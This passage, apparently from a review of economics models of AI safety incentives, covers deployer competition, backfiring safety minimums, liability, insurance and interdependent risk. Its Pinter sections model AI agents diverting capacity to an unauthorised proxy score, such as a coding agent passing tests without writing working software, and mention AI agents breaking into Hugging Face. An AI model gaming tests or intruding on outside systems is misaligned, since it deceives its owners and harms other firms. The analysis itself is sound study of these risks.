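Tsoy finds that competing deployers want more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A deployer that reduces its accident costs can sell more, but many of the extra sales come from its rivals, an effect economists call business stealing. The deployer counts its whole gain and ignores its rivals' losses. With γ = ½ and ten firms, rivals together lose 75 cents for every dollar the safer firm gains. With a hundred firms, they lose 97 cents. If β = 1, each firm therefore wants twice as much safety data as a cartel would choose for it when there are ten firms, and nearly six times as much when there are a hundred.

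Profit is a narrow standard, so Tsoy also compares spending with the level that maximises market welfare, the sum of profits and what consumers gain from their purchases. Lower costs mean lower prices, which makes safety more valuable by this measure. Even so, the deployers want more than the best level once

γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2.

Spending is too high when there are at least three firms at γ = 0.8, eight at γ = ½, or 47 at γ = 0.2. With γ = ½ and β = 1, it is 13% too low for two firms and 3% too high for ten, and it is never more than about 15% too high.

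Crowded markets are not necessarily safe. In the example, as the number of firms rises from ten to a hundred, k_m drops from 1,000 to 368, but the level that maximises industry profit drops from 500 to 63. Deployers therefore go from spending twice the profit-maximising level to spending almost six times that level.

Market welfare leaves out harm to consumers, and including it can easily reverse the result. Under the adjustment in Tsoy's appendix, with ten firms and γ = ½, deployers spend too little if customers bear more than about 8 cents of uncompensated, avoidable harm for each dollar that accidents cost the firm. With very many firms, the threshold is 33 cents. The travel agency that compensates one misled customer in ten leaves nine dollars of harm uncompensated for every dollar it pays out. If compensation is its only accident cost, each of ten such agencies would need nearly three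 times as much safety data as it wants to buy. Accidents that training cannot prevent have the opposite effect, because safety spending that lowers costs and expands sales also produces more of them.

The most restrictive assumption for a market of small firms is that AI is not disruptive. Tsoy requires AI's cost advantage and the possible accident costs to be small compared with a firm's profit margin, so that neither can drive a firm out of business. Margins shrink as the number of firms grows. With γ = ½ and 1 − a − w = ½, the cost advantage and accident costs together must be well below 0.125 with ten firms, 0.015 with a hundred and 0.0015 with a thousand. The thousand-firm row of the table is therefore reliable only where accidents add very little to a deployer's costs, although Tsoy suggests that the condition could apply only to the accident costs that remain after training. The assumption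 also rules out a case that appeared in the Cournot calculations, where a safety measure cost more than the firm's margin and closed it down. The main results treat all deployers as alike and, as noted earlier, leave out catastrophic risks.

### A minimum standard that backfires

Laufer and colleagues also have the provider invest first and the deployer build on the result. Before either invests, the two fix their shares of the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the provider, the deployer or both. The rule backfires if the finished product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

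*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simpler game that models only safety and can be solved by hand. The provider brings the model to safety level x at a cost of x², and the deployer raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². Revenue equals y, and each firm takes half.

Without a rule, one more unit of safety is worth ½ to the deployer, so the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever the provider has built. The provider makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

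Suppose the law requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. If the provider now spends nothing on safety, the deployer has to raise it from 0 to 0.49 by itself. That costs the deployer 0.2401, slightly less than its 0.245 half of the revenue, so it prefers complying to leaving the market. The provider also receives 0.245, at no cost, which is more than its earlier profit.

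| Minimum safety | Provider contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Provider 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The deployer puts in almost twice as much effort under the second rule, and the product is still slightly worse. Lower minimums can do more damage. In this game, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer's article for general readers, Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares such a rule to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requiring nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

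In the last row, a minimum investment for each firm doubles safety and raises both firms' profits by a third. Without this rule, neither firm can trust the other to invest more, because once the provider has invested, the deployer does best by adding only 0.25. A minimum for the provider alone also improves safety, but it lowers the provider's profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak minimum safety requirement lowers safety. They stress that this shows what can happen and does not measure the effect of any actual law. When they let the firms bargain over revenue shares before investing, some rules still lowered safety, but only modestly and within a narrow range. Their real-world examples are analogies from outside AI. Amazon, for example, has denied liability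 for crashes involving delivery firms it contracts, while investigations documented the pressure that its policies put on those firms.

### Why Tsoy finds no such backfire

Tsoy attributes the backfire to the quadratic costs and to the lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. But Laufer and colleagues found backfires in a model with bargaining, so leaving it out cannot in itself explain the backfire. Whether one occurs depends on when the firms bargain and what they divide.

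In Tsoy's model, the provider and the deployer negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, and they divide what remains after the deployer's safety costs. A provider that leaves more of the safety work to deployers therefore receives a lower fee. Under a revenue share fixed in advance, by contrast, the deployer pays the whole cost of the extra work.

The backfire disappears from the small game if, with no other change, the two firms split revenue minus the deployer's costs equally after the provider has invested. The deployer then adds 0.5, because the fee no longer takes half of each improvement. The provider still contributes 0.25, final safety is 0.75, and the provider earns 0.1875. If the law sets a minimum of 0.74 for the deployer and the provider responds by spending nothing, the provider's profit drops to 0.096, so it has no reason to cut back.

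The behaviour of Tsoy's deployers would also prevent a backfire by itself. They aim for a total of k_m and fill any gap the provider leaves, so a minimum below k_m requires only what they would do anyway. The deployer in the small game, by contrast, adds 0.25 whatever the provider does. It fills a larger gap only because the law requires it to, and the provider takes advantage of that.

In Tsoy's model, stricter minimums for deployers can increase the provider's spending, because the provider can charge for saving its customers the cost of compliance. In the thousand-firm example, the provider responds to a 200-unit minimum for deployers by raising its contribution from 152 to 200, and the deployers still add nothing. At 300, the provider supplies 250 and each deployer adds 50. If the minimum is too strict, deployers may give up AI or the provider may leave the market. By contrast, shifting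 existing accident liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fees, if the provider and deployer also negotiate how much safety data the deployer will add.

Which model fits better depends on the contract. A large deployer that negotiates its own terms can demand a lower fee when the provider leaves it more to do. A travel agency that pays a posted price can only accept it or go elsewhere. If it stays, it bears the cost of the extra work alone, much like the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' model. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between providers could limit backfiring, since deployers would favour providers that had already invested in safety.

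They leave competition among many deployers to future work, but the small game gives a rough idea of what happens when only some deployers adopt a standard. Suppose a hundred identical deployers use the same model without competing with one another, and the provider's costs are a hundred times as large. If one deployer publicly commits to a minimum safety level of 0.49, the provider changes nothing, because weakening the model would reduce its revenue from the other 99. Once nine have committed, the provider earns slightly more by lowering its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.23. The nine still deliver 0.49, while the safety of the other 91 products falls from 0.50 to about 0.48.

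## Models in which each firm is too small to affect a common loss

In Tsoy's model, a deployer that skimps on safety bears the losses from its own accidents. A common loss falls on careful and careless firms alike. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that are each too small to affect such a loss. These firms still spend money to control their AI agents, because an uncontrolled agent wastes its owner's money. Under some conditions, they even spend too much.

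### How agents divert capacity

Each firm owns computing capacity A and delegates it to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the remaining b to a task the owner never authorised. In Pinter's running example, a software company's coding agent spends some of its capacity on passing performance tests without producing the software the company wanted. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity. After the agent has divided the capacity, the owner hires workers, who produce more when the agent does more useful work.

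The agent maximises

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The second term is the "proxy score", an apparent achievement that is worth nothing to the owner. The parameter ψ is the weight on this score in the agent's objective, and b₀ governs how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The factor m is the fraction of its profit that the firm expects to keep after allowing for a common loss.

That loss occurs with probability

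q = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where X is total diversion across all firms. If it happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of output, so m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. The formula for q follows if diversion causes incidents at random, in proportion to its amount, and a fixed share of those incidents spread to everyone. One such incident is enough, and ξ measures how readily diversion produces them.

Problems at one firm can spread to others when its AI agents attack outside systems, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They can also spread when many firms depend on the same software. Pinter's example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Immediately after the update, researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied.

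### Wages pull one way and risk the other

Two forces determine how much capacity the agents divert. One, which Pinter calls price discipline, works through wages. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work for people to build on, so they want fewer workers at the going wage. The supply of workers is fixed, so the wage falls. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Profit is part of each agent's objective, so this discourages further diversion.

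Feedback from the common risk pushes in the opposite direction. More diversion makes the loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit. Assuming the loss does not reduce the proxy score, useful work then becomes less attractive to the agent by comparison, and the agent diverts more. If the loss reduced the score and the profit in the same proportion, this feedback would vanish, although diversion would still endanger other firms.

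The model has only one equilibrium when q is constant, but when q depends on diversion, different expectations can sustain different equilibria. In Pinter's example, total capacity is 1 and three levels of diversion are each consistent with what the agents expect.

| Diversion | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected output that people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
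| 0.35 | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

In the worst equilibrium, useful AI work is so scarce that one more unit of it earns five times as much, before any loss, as in the best equilibrium. But firms expect to keep only about 2% of their profit, compared with 86% in the best equilibrium, so the agents still divert most of their capacity. The middle equilibrium is unstable, meaning that a small error in agents' expectations grows each time they revise them. The parameters are extreme, since a common loss destroys 99% of output and diverting a tenth of all capacity creates a 39% chance of that loss.

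No single firm can move this economy from the worst equilibrium to the best one. In the worst equilibrium, a firm with a perfectly obedient agent would still face a 99% chance of losing nearly everything. Firms acting together would also achieve little at first. Cutting total diversion by 0.01 would lower the chance of a loss by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because so many other incidents could still cause it. In the best equilibrium, the same cut lowers the chance by more than four percentage points.

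### What an owner leaves out

The model assumes a continuum of owners, so each owner has zero effect on the probability of a common loss and takes that probability as given. The model's formulas show why an owner's effect can still be important in a real market.

Suppose there are N equal firms instead of a continuum, each with output Y, and let X stand for average diversion per firm. If one firm diverts δ less, X falls by δ/N and q falls by about ξe^(−ξX)δ/N. The loss it helps to prevent is N(1 − ρ)Y, the damage to all the firms together. The two Ns cancel, so expected losses across the economy fall by

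(1 − ρ)Yξe^(−ξX)δ,

whether there are ten firms or ten million. What shrinks is the careful firm's own share of the benefit, 1/N, which reaches zero in the continuum, so the owner leaves the benefit out of its calculation. The cancellation requires the danger to depend on the average amount of diversion and the damage to grow in proportion to the economy.

The omission also affects how much capacity AI firms install. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms add capacity until the benefit to the owner of another unit equals its cost, which is 0.200 in units of welfare. If every firm adds that unit, it is worth only 0.141 to society. About three quarters of the gap comes from the higher chance of a common loss. Most of the rest arises because expansion by all firms raises wages, which weakens price discipline. Welfare would be highest if firms installed 14% less capacity.

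Holding back can also raise the common risk. Pinter adds a second sector, as when software and devices go into one final product. In the numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. If the second sector installs more capacity, its product becomes plentiful and the first sector's becomes relatively scarce and more valuable, which draws the first sector's agents back to useful work. Each extra unit in the second sector lowers total diversion by 0.021. Restraint in the second sector would therefore raise the risk, much as a careful agency can raise total harm by sending customers to worse rivals. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

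### Verification by one firm and by all

The model represents safety spending as verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for code that only looks right. An owner chooses a verification intensity s, which multiplies ψ, the agent's weight on the proxy score, by e^(−s) and costs κ_s s²/2, where κ_s is a constant. Raising s by 0.1 therefore cuts ψ by about a tenth.

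In Pinter's worked example, each firm installs a capacity of 1.196 and verifies at an intensity of 0.812, which cuts the weight by 56%. It spends 0.132 on verification and 0.358 on capacity. Its agent still diverts 0.443, or 37% of capacity. If no firm verified and capacity stayed the same, agents would divert about 62%. So owners with no influence on the common risk, and no legal duty to reduce it, still verify substantially because it gets them more useful work.

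If one owner alone raises s by another 0.1, wages and the common risk do not change, and that firm's agent diverts about 0.037 less. If every owner does the same, useful production grows everywhere, and competition for workers raises wages. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so the agents return some of their capacity to the proxy task, and diversion at each firm falls by 0.034 rather than 0.037. The smaller risk of a common loss encourages useful work, which makes up about a quarter of the difference.

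Each owner calculates its return at an unchanged wage, so it overestimates what verification will bring once all owners have bought it. Without a common risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much, and people would gain from a small coordinated cut. The common risk pushes owners toward buying too little, because verification at one firm also protects all the others. In the example, the two effects balance when the chance of a common loss is roughly 1%, but the actual chance is 4.3%, so owners buy too little.

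Pinter gets a firmer result for shifting spending from capacity to verification. A small coordinated shift from the levels firms choose for themselves always raises welfare, provided that agents divert some capacity, diversion affects the common risk, and the feedback from that risk is not strong enough to make the equilibrium unstable. In the worked example, if every firm raises s from 0.81 to 0.86 and pays for it by installing 0.027 less capacity, useful capacity hardly changes because better control makes up for the smaller stock. Diversion falls from 0.443 to about 0.415, and the chance of a common loss falls from 4.3% to 4.1%.

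This gain exists because firms choose their mix of capacity and verification for the useful work it produces and ignore the diversion that remains. The owner is indifferent between two mixes that cost the same and produce the same useful work, even if one leaves less diversion.

A single firm at its private optimum also loses almost nothing by moving a little money from capacity to verification, because its useful capacity and its spending both stay nearly the same. If only one firm in the example makes the shift just described, its diversion falls by 6%, at a cost of about 0.2% of its AI spending. With N equal firms in place of the continuum, the lower risk is worth about five times that cost to the economy as a whole, for any N. A smaller shift has an even higher ratio of benefit to cost. Pinter does not discuss a firm acting alone, but this result follows from the conditions for the firm's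 best choice. It suggests that a deployer's cheapest contribution may be to install slightly less AI and check it slightly more.

### Fewer and larger controllers

Agents at different firms need not act separately. Pinter also considers N controllers, each of which directs the agents at an equal share 1/N of firms. An outside provider that manages AI for many software companies would be an example. A controller values the combined profits and proxy scores of the firms it serves, and it is large enough to affect wages and the common risk. When all controllers choose alike, they divert capacity up to the point where

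ψ/(b₀ + b) = m(γY/a) × [1 − ℓ/N + (1 − ℓ)ea/(γN)].

Here ℓ is labour's share of output, γ is the percentage by which output grows when useful AI work grows by 1%, and e is the proportional fall in m when total diversion rises by one unit. When N is very large, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as for atomistic agents.

The term −ℓ/N is the wage-bill effect. A large controller recognises that diverting capacity lowers the wages paid by all the firms it serves, so it diverts more. For society, this saving is only a transfer from workers to firms. The last term reflects the controller's concern for the common risk, which leads it to divert less because diversion by its agents threatens the profits of all its clients.

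Both terms contain 1/N, so at a given allocation the number of controllers affects the size of the combined correction but not its sign, which depends on whether ea exceeds γℓ/(1 − ℓ). The table shows solutions to the condition for two extreme cases, with a capacity of 1 and the parameters Pinter uses to illustrate this extension. The value ξ = 1 is added here.

| How diversion affects the common risk | Diversion with very many controllers | Diversion with one controller |
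|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Strongly (ξ = 1) | 0.38 | 0.24 |

When the common risk does not respond, a single controller diverts nearly 50% more than many small ones. When it responds strongly, the single controller diverts over a third less. Fewer, larger decision-makers do not necessarily take better care of a shared danger, even though each bears more of it, because in this model they also have more power over prices and may use it in a way that increases the danger.

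These controllers are AI systems with a misaligned objective, so the result does not directly apply to the human owners of large deployers. It applies more closely to a market where thousands of firms let a few outside systems manage their agents.

### Guesses about the size of the risk

Nobody has measured how much capacity agents divert across an economy or how much this raises the chance of a common loss. Pinter asked four language models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) for estimates and collected three answers from each. The scenario was 10,000 identical software firms over one year. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

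The model has a single equilibrium for each of the twelve sets of central answers. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss in the year is 0.1% to 1.3%. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The low diversion is mostly an assumption, because it comes from the language models' answers, which differed on what counts as diversion. The language models also generated 36 scenarios, two of which imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, could not verify the exact versions of the language models, and suggests using data on real agents instead.

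The answers still allow a rough comparison. When an agent diverts one more unit, its owner loses some profit and the whole economy faces a slightly higher risk. By the formula for expected losses above, the added loss to the economy is 7% to 34% of the owner's lost profit, depending on which set of central answers one uses. On these guesses, the owner's lost profit accounts for most of the reason to control an agent, and the added loss to the economy is modest but not negligible.

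The same answers are less reassuring about the controllers, because they imply that larger controllers would divert more. Concern about the common risk would outweigh the wage-bill effect only if ea exceeded 0.15, and it is below 0.04 in all twelve sets. With the first set of answers from Claude, agents acting separately divert about 2% of capacity, while solving the controllers' condition gives about 5% for ten controllers and about 45% for a single one.

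### Verifying only as far as liability reaches

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are much more pessimistic about what deployers will do unprompted. In their model, AI makes work ever cheaper to carry out, but human checking remains slow and expensive. A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the wage, and it checks the result only when the check costs less than a verification budget B. Firms therefore deploy AI on many tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and unnoticed errors accumulate.

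Verification by one deployer helps the others, because it creates precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a continuum of deployers, each of which chooses an effort v at a rising marginal cost κ′(v). Everyone's effort together determines the share of AI work that firms can verify. If a deployer bears a fraction ϑ of the social cost of bad output, it expands its effort until

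κ′(v) = ϑ × (the harm that one more unit of effort prevents).

The best level of effort for society is the one a deployer would choose if it bore the whole loss (ϑ = 1). If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort and each unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm, a deployer that bears a tenth of the loss makes a tenth of that effort, and it makes no effort when ϑ = 0.

This last result conflicts with Pinter's, where atomistic owners verify without any liability. The results differ because verification in Pinter's model benefits the firm itself by turning wasted capacity into useful work, whereas Catalini and colleagues count only the reduction in harm. Pinter's model fits a coding agent that fakes its test results, since its owner wants working software. The model from Catalini and colleagues fits output that sells well but fails years later, when the loss falls on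 someone else. Most deployers probably face both kinds of failure.

The formula also holds only if the law charges each deployer for the harm that its own effort would have prevented. In a continuum, one deployer's effort does not change the total harm, so a deployer charged a fixed share of that total would face the same bill whatever it did and would make no effort. Courts can sometimes establish how much harm a deployer's effort would have prevented in the case of a wrong booking, but this is much harder for a failure to which thousands of firms contributed.

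Catalini and colleagues use the term "priced liability wedge" for the cost of failure that liability puts on the deployer. When the wedge is higher, the deployer maximises profit by spending more on verification. The travel agency that compensated one in ten misled customers had no reason to pay $3,000 for testing that would prevent $4,000 of harm, but the testing would save the agency money if it had to pay for more than three quarters of the harm.

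Catalini and colleagues therefore expect deployers to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm, and to do without them where harms are diffuse or enforcement is weak. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails would all raise the budget for checking. Firms would then compete to guarantee results, and those with enough capital to back their guarantees would have an advantage. A few large underwriters might come to dominate careful verification while everyone else sells unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues only sketch these extensions and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

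Liability could also encourage ineffective checking. A deployer that needs to show it has verified its output may use another AI system because it costs far less than an expert. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built the same way as the agent is likely to miss the same errors. Measured verification would then rise while the output became less reliable.

### What insurance can and cannot add

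Liability faces a more basic obstacle with a common loss, because the firm that causes it can't pay for most of the damage. Suppose each of the 10,000 firms in the language-model survey's setting produces $2 million a year. One set of central answers puts the chance of a common loss at 0.2% and the damage at 10% of output, which is $2 billion, or a thousand times the annual output of the firm whose agent set it off. That firm, which lawyers would call judgment-proof, would go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of the bill, so the threat of having to pay the rest could not influence it beforehand.

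Insurance can partly solve this by replacing a bill the firm could not pay with a regular premium. Each firm's share of the expected damage in this example is only about $400 a year. If the premium falls when a firm verifies more, the firm has a reason to take into account harm it could never pay for alone.

But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, set premiums according to individual risk, monitor behaviour, require safety practices and refuse claims from firms that break the terms. Some have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

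According to Trout's summary, critics of regulation by insurance cite many cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or underpriced risks to win market share. Some insurers even encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying only on paper or hiding information. Hiding information would be especially harmful here, since firms need to know about one another's incidents to judge a common risk.

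Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, where the market does little to discipline firms. Customers already punish careless sellers for small risks and defective products, so insurers have less to add there. By this reasoning, insurance would do more about a common loss than about bad travel advice. But Trout doubts that the market will provide catastrophe cover by default. He proposes a narrow legal mandate under which a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its members, covers a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks.

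Insuring thousands of deployers would be different, because a single loss would hit all of them at once. In the example, the firms would together pay about $4 million a year for protection against a loss of $2 billion. Adding more firms would not spread the risk, so the insurer would need a great deal of capital or government backing. Monitoring is also expensive relative to the premium. The twelve sets of survey answers imply a fair premium of between $240 and $4,800 a year for a firm of this size, and the lower end would hardly pay for an inspection. An insurer would probably have to impose standard conditions on all its customers, such as a list of approved models and tests. If many deployers accepted these conditions, they could bring about the coordinated shift towards verification that no firm in Pinter's model has a reason to begin.

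Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside rules that make one party liable regardless of fault, or make it the only party liable. If only the developer were liable, a small deployer would have no liability for a catastrophe. The deployer's care would then depend on the contract terms the developer set for using the model under pressure from its insurer.

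## How separate risks combine into a total

In Pinter's model, the chance of a common loss depends on total diversion, so one firm's carelessness adds to the danger just as another's does. Other risks combine differently. Some systems fail as soon as any firm makes a mistake, others fail only when many firms go wrong together, and sometimes a single alert firm can protect everyone. How much a small firm matters depends heavily on which of these patterns applies.

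Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good, such as a flood defence that protects everyone regardless of who pays for it, add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) worked out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

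For accidents that happen by chance, probabilities are easier to work with than effort. Let h be the harm a firm causes, p the chance that it fails, and d the chance that it stops a danger in time. Suppose for now that firms fail or succeed independently.

| How the harm arises | Total | Effect of one firm's care |
|---|---|---|
| Harms add up | h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ | h |
| Any one failure causes the loss | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | p × the chance that no other firm fails |
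| One success prevents the loss | (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ) | d × the chance that no other firm succeeds |
| More than T failures cause the loss | the chance that more than T firms fail | p × the chance that exactly T others fail |

Bad travel advice belongs in the first row, where a firm's effect does not depend on how careful the other firms are, apart from replacement. In the other three rows, whether a firm's care changes the outcome depends on what the other firms do, and the probability that it makes a difference can be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one.

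### When any failure is enough

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, apply the any-failure rule to firms racing to develop AI. They multiply the firms' chances of not causing a disaster to get the chance that no firm causes one. The same formula works for deployers. Suppose each of n deployers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss that all n would share equally.

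| Deployers | Chance of the loss | Reduction if one firm removes its risk | Worth to all firms | Worth to that firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.00099 | $991,000 | $99,100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00091 | $906,000 | $9,060 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.00037 | $368,000 | $368 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.00000005 | $45 | under 1 cent |

With 1,000 deployers, one firm that removes its risk lowers the chance of the loss from 63.23% to 63.19%. Although this change is too small to notice in the total, it is worth $368,000 to the firms together. The firm that removed its risk receives $368 of that.

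The sceptic is right in the last row. With 10,000 risky firms, somebody will almost certainly cause the loss, and one firm's care is worth only $45 to everyone. That value is low mainly because the other firms' risks leave almost no chance of avoiding the loss, rather than because of the firm's size. The worst of Pinter's equilibria has the same feature.

A deployer's precautions also become more valuable as other deployers take more precautions. If half of the 1,000 deployers had already removed their risk, removing the next one's would be worth $607,000 to the group, and removing the last one's would be worth $1 million. Removing all 1,000 risks is worth $632 million, whereas multiplying the first firm's $368,000 by 1,000 gives only $368 million. An estimate that assumes other firms are careless therefore understates what each firm contributes to a market-wide improvement.

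### How a few firms can tip the rest

The private benefit of removing a risk also rises as other firms remove theirs. A firm in the 1,000-deployer market gains $368 from removing its risk when nobody else does, and $1,000 when everybody else does, because it gains nothing if another firm causes the loss anyway. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) builds a theory on this effect, starting with airlines that transfer bags to one another. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that another airline accepted. Let p be the chance that an airline's own unscreened bags destroy one of its planes, q the chance that a transferred bag does, and L the loss. Screening is worth pL to an airline with careful partners but only p(1 − q)L to one with careless partners.

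When firms are alike, this often produces two equilibria: either every firm invests in protection or none does. Suppose that removing the risk costs each of the 1,000 deployers $700. Doing so is worth only $368 to a firm that expects no others to invest, so it won't pay, but it is worth $1,000 to a firm that expects all the others to invest. Once 643 firms have invested, each of the remaining 357 does better by investing too, so they all do.

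Adding firms weakens each firm's incentive to protect itself more in some systems than in others. In a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, the benefit of protecting a machine approaches zero as unprotected machines multiply. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so careless airlines don't all endanger the same partner at once. The formula in *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) implies that an airline with very many careless partners still gets at least 37% of the full benefit of screening. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 63%, but by the formula that is the share lost.

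When firms differ, a much smaller group than 643 in 1,000 may be enough to get the rest to follow. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines. Two each face a 10% chance that their own bags cause a loss of 1,000, and screening costs them 85. The third is much more likely to pass a bomb on to another airline. As long as it does not screen, screening is worth at most 75 to each of the others, so they don't screen either. If it starts screening, perhaps because a regulator requires it, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others, and they screen too.

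A "minimal critical coalition" is the smallest group of firms whose safer choices would lead all the others to follow. If each firm is equally likely to pass its failures to any other, this coalition consists of the firms that endanger others most. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, add that getting the smallest such coalition to change is also the cheapest way to bring about the wider shift. Among deployers, the most likely members are firms whose agents deal directly with many other companies' systems, such as a large booking platform. A small agency would probably not belong, but it could start a cascade, in which one firm's change leads a second to change and the two together lead a third to do so.

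In some markets where any one failure is enough to cause disaster, tipping is impossible. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on modelling AI governance, describes a two-firm game in which a firm can triple its payoff by taking a risk that has a 50% chance of leaving both firms with nothing. Each firm earns 1 if both play safe and expects 0.75 if both take the risk. Both still take it, because the risk raises a firm's expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 if its rival is safe and from 0.5 to 0.75 if its rival is risky. A rival's risk-taking halves a firm's expected payoff whether or not that firm is safe, because the disaster also wipes out the profit from carelessness. An airline, by contrast, pays the full cost of screening whatever other airlines do. If more firms joined the two-firm game, no number of safe firms could tip the rest, although each safe firm would double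 every other firm's expected payoff.

Attackers prefer poorly defended targets, so when one firm improves its security, they may turn to its neighbours. Heal and Kunreuther find that this should make tipping easier, since the neighbours now have more reason to protect themselves. Until they do, part of the first firm's risk may have shifted to them.

### Shared defences

Firms sometimes pay into a common defence, such as a set of safety tests for a model they all use. Suppose that each firm faces some chance of a $1 million loss, and every $1,000 spent on the defence lowers that chance by 1% of its current level. A firm deciding alone stops paying when the chance has fallen to 10%, because the next $1,000 would reduce its expected loss by only $1,000. Since each firm counts only its own loss, total spending stops at about $230,000, whether the market has ten firms or a thousand. A thousand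 firms acting together would spend about $921,000 and reduce the chance to 0.01%.

Here, one firm's voluntary spending strengthens the defence only after it has replaced everything the other firms would have spent. Until then, if the firm volunteers $50,000, the others spend $50,000 less. Varian shows that the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs ends up paying for everything, so a small deployer's contribution may just save money for a large one. After the others have nothing left to cut, more spending can be very valuable. With 1,000 firms, the next $1,000 after the first $230,000 is worth $1 million to the group.

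Under a strict weakest-link rule, only the least careful firm's choices affect the total risk. Hirshleifer found that people tend to underprovide a shared good much less under this rule than when contributions add up. No firm can leave the work to others, because doing less worsens the result for itself too. Varian finds that when firms are identical, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, however many firms there are. When firms differ, the one with the lowest benefit from safety relative to its cost sets the level for all, so adding firms tends to make the system less reliable. Making firms pay whenever the system fails is generally not enough to fix this. Courts need to set a standard of due care and make only the firms that fall below it pay.

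This relatively encouraging result does not apply to the 1,000 deployers with independent risks. When only the lowest effort counts, extra effort helps only if every firm supplies it, so each firm faces the same balance of costs and benefits as the group. With independent risks, one firm's extra care helps everyone even if no other firm matches it, but that firm receives only a thousandth of the benefit.

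The best-shot rule fits the search for a fault in a shared model, if one discovery is enough for the provider to fix it for everyone. Suppose each deployer has a 10% chance of finding the fault before it does damage. Nine deployers all miss it 39% of the time and ten all miss it 35% of the time, so the tenth still helps. A hundred deployers all miss it about 0.003% of the time, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. The hundredth can be spared, but only if the other 99 are searching, and each of them would prefer to leave the search to someone else. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worst under this rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the predicted ranking in the laboratory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

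### Acts that rarely cross a threshold

Philosophers have debated thresholds mostly through examples about shopping. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) considers a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. On this view, the small chance of a large effect makes up for the likelihood that an act does nothing.

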